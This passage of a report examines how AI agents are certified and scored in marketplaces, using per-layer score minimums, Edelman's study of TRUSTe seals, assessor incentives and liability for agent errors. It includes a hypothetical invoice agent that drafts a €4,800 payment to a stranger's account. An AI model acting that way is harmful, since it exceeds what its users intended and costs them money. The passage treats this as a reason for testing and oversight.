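As Hood points out, a Tier 1 agent can have a score of 0.30, and its tier alone makes it eligible for financial transactions. The system receiving its request has to check the score separately and decide whether 0.30 is enough.

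### Why one combined score can mislead

Buyers can sort by a single number, and a purchasing agent can follow a rule such as "buy nothing below 0.75". But in that number, a strong result in one area can make up for a weak result in another.

This example uses two invented invoice agents. Each agent's behaviour score is the share of 50 test tasks it completed successfully in all four runs. Reviewers set the other scores.

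| Layer | Agent A | Agent B | Minimum for a payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Manifest and permissions | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Records and undo | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | |

The purchasing agent's rule would accept both Agent A and Agent B. Agent A comes from a well-known company with excellent paperwork, but it failed at least once on 30 of the 50 tasks. Agent B comes from a small firm and failed at least once on 8 of them.

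Hood warns against simple averages and suggests letting a low score in certain areas dominate the total. Hood's examples are the agent's origin and technical evidence about the environment it runs in, and they don't include its behaviour. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root, a common way to penalise low scores, hardly helps here, since Agent A drops to 0.75 and Agent B stays at 0.80.

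The alternative is to set a minimum for each layer. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's score in layer *i* and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the minimum, the agent qualifies only if

$$s_i \geq m_i \quad \text{for every layer } i$$

Agent A now fails on behaviour, whatever its publisher's reputation. Forbidden actions need a separate condition, because an agent that drafts payments to strangers shouldn't qualify, however high its score.

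Microsoft's certification already works partly this way. Each control is worth one to three points, and the publisher must reach a minimum percentage in each of three areas: application security, operations and data handling. Some gaps, such as missing multi-factor login for administrators, cause the publisher to fail regardless of its score. Microsoft keeps the minimum percentages secret, which makes it harder for publishers to aim for the bare minimum but also prevents buyers from knowing how demanding the certification was.

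Minimums can also misjudge agents that score close to them. Agent B's 42 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%, so its true rate may be below the 80% minimum. To be fairly confident that an agent meets the minimum, the operator would have to require 46 out of 50, which would turn away many agents that do meet it. A larger test is fairer but costs more. The minimums should also depend on the job, since an agent that only reads purchase orders doesn't need to meet a payment agent's standard.

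### Edelman's study of website seals

Trust badges can cause worse problems than leaving out information. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the most visited websites.

Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

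| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Certified sites were more than twice as likely as uncertified sites to be untrustworthy. This could be because they tended to be more complex and had more ways to fail, so Edelman also compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant. The published coefficients imply that, among these sites, certified ones were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy.

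Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to take part. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy})$$

In these data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, so a dishonest site could easily get the seal. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

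Edelman suggests that many visitors were slow to see through such a seal because the first members were reputable companies that gave it a good name. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. These ratings were all recent, so the trend reflects which sites joined, not how they behaved in earlier years.

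A rival seal from BBBOnLine did better, with three untrustworthy sites among 287, though the difference is too small to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine charged similar fees, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999, but examined applicants more closely. These checks led to a backlog, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This is evidence of some screening, but it doesn't address the study's comparison. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict in the same way. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors cared about spam and spyware regardless of what the rules covered.

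The same mismatch could easily arise with agents if buyers take a badge for secure servers as a sign of accurate work. Dishonest publishers also have the same reason to seek a badge that is easy to get. But the study did not measure how often agent badges mislead. A marketplace can test the products it lists and withdraw them, and corporate buyers often do their own reviews. An operator could repeat Edelman's comparison by checking whether it later revokes a larger share of its badged agents than of the others. It would have to allow for heavier use of badged agents, which exposes more of their faults.

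### Who pays for the checks

Certifiers earn money for each certificate they issue but nothing for rejecting an applicant, as Edelman (2006) observed. A marketplace that takes a commission has a similar problem. Suppose it keeps 3% of sales, and the invoice firm has 1,000 customers who each pay €200 a month. Suspending the agent is certain to cost the marketplace €6,000 a month, while keeping it listed risks a scandal that could cost far more but may never happen.

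Publishers often pay their own assessors too. Microsoft sends applicants for certification to Claranet, which charges them a fixed price for 6.5 days of work (*Microsoft 365 App Compliance Certification*). Claranet also sells them penetration tests and consultancy, so it may end up judging a system it helped to improve. In the arrangement's favour, Claranet agrees the price before the assessment starts, and publishers apparently can't shop around for a more lenient assessor. But Claranet earns repeat business only from publishers that stay in the programme.

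As recently as 2024, Microsoft paid the full cost of the audit for publishers that could supply the evidence. It still offers up to 12 days of free penetration testing to publishers that don't already have it. These subsidies help small firms, but the operator can withdraw them at any time.

Repeated behaviour tests would add to the cost. As a rough illustration, 200 runs might cost €100 in model fees, plus €330 for people to regrade 66 of them at five minutes each. Weekly testing would then cost about €22,000 a year. That is less than 1% of sales for the firm with 1,000 customers, but over 90% for one with ten. Most of the money pays for people's time, so cheaper models won't solve the problem.

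The marketplace operator could choose the assessors and pay them from a small levy on all sales. Small publishers would pay in proportion to their sales, and no publisher could pick a lenient assessor. The operator would still earn more when agents pass, so an outside auditor should repeat some assessments.

Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care, and publishing the complaints they receive. Liability would give certifiers a reason to refuse a bad product, but they would probably raise their fees and avoid small or unusual publishers. Publishing complaints costs little, but the complaints need to appear beside a measure of use, since an agent with 10,000 customers will attract more of them than one with ten. A competitor may also file false complaints.

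*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes testing agents' claimed abilities and storing proof of the results on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Each agent's reputation would stay attached to a lasting identity. This would stop publishers from deleting bad results, but it would not make a poor test more reliable. The design also lets creators sell tradable tokens linked to their agents, which gives them another reason to inflate the agents' reputations.

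### When the certifier breaks its own promise

TRUSTe had promised to recheck every year the members that carried its seal. The FTC (2015), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Under the settlement, TRUSTe paid $200,000 and may not misrepresent its certification process.

That is less than $200 for each missed review. Advocacy groups called the sum "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC replied that the sum was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had received for the reviews it never did.

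The case was about a broken promise, not whether any certified site had harmed somebody. A marketplace that advertises monthly retests of its agents and skips them could face a similar complaint in the United States. A specific badge, such as "tested on 3 December 2026", is therefore the safest for an operator and the most useful for buyers.

Courts can also hold a certifier responsible for harm. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a shopper had slipped in shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, even though it had neither made nor sold the shoes.

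### Who may be liable for a bad payment

Suppose the invoice agent drafts a payment of €4,800 to a stranger's account, an accountant releases it, and the bank can't recover the money. Several parties might have to pay, depending on their contracts and the country's law:

| Party | Why it might be liable | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The agent didn't work as the contract promised | A cap on damages; the accountant approved the payment |
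| Marketplace | It advertised a check that it never made | Its terms exclude liability for other companies' products |
| Assessor | It was careless, and the buyer relied on its badge | It had no contract with the buyer, and it never tested payments |
| Model provider | It broke its agreement with the publisher | Its terms warn that the model makes mistakes |

The buyer bears any losses it can't recover from the other parties. The American bank JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

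The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't help this buyer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, and a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for a defect even if the company wasn't careless. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. According to ActuIA, the directive doesn't cover lost money.

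The directive matters more for agents such as one that reminds patients to take their medicine. The maker remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale if they come from something the maker controls, including updates. If the maker refuses a court's order to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, so good records can protect an honest publisher.

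A consumer marketplace can also become liable under the directive if it presents a product in a way that makes an average consumer think the marketplace supplies or controls it, and then fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request. A large badge in the marketplace's own name might help meet the first condition, though a court would presumably look at the whole listing.

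A marketplace that follows Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act should be able to name the company easily. Before a trader can sell to consumers, the marketplace must collect the trader's contact details, a copy of an identity document, payment details and any company registration number, and make its best efforts to check them. These duties don't cover a marketplace that sells only to businesses, and small marketplaces are generally exempt, so an operator that lists finance agents may need to adopt such checks voluntarily.

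The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, keep any logs they control for at least six months and monitor the systems after sale. Businesses that use these systems must also monitor them and keep logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would be covered from the 2027 date. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk.

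The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discuss the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies behind one system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

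In the United States, a buyer in this position would rely mostly on its contract and on state law. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in California by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the buyer still has to prove the rest of its case.

For a business buyer in either place, the contract will usually matter most, especially its cap on damages. If the invoice firm limits its liability to a year's fees, the finance department can recover at most €2,400, while the agent may draft €25,000 of payments in a day. The buyer can ask for a higher cap or insurance, or lower the agent's daily limit to an amount it can afford to lose.
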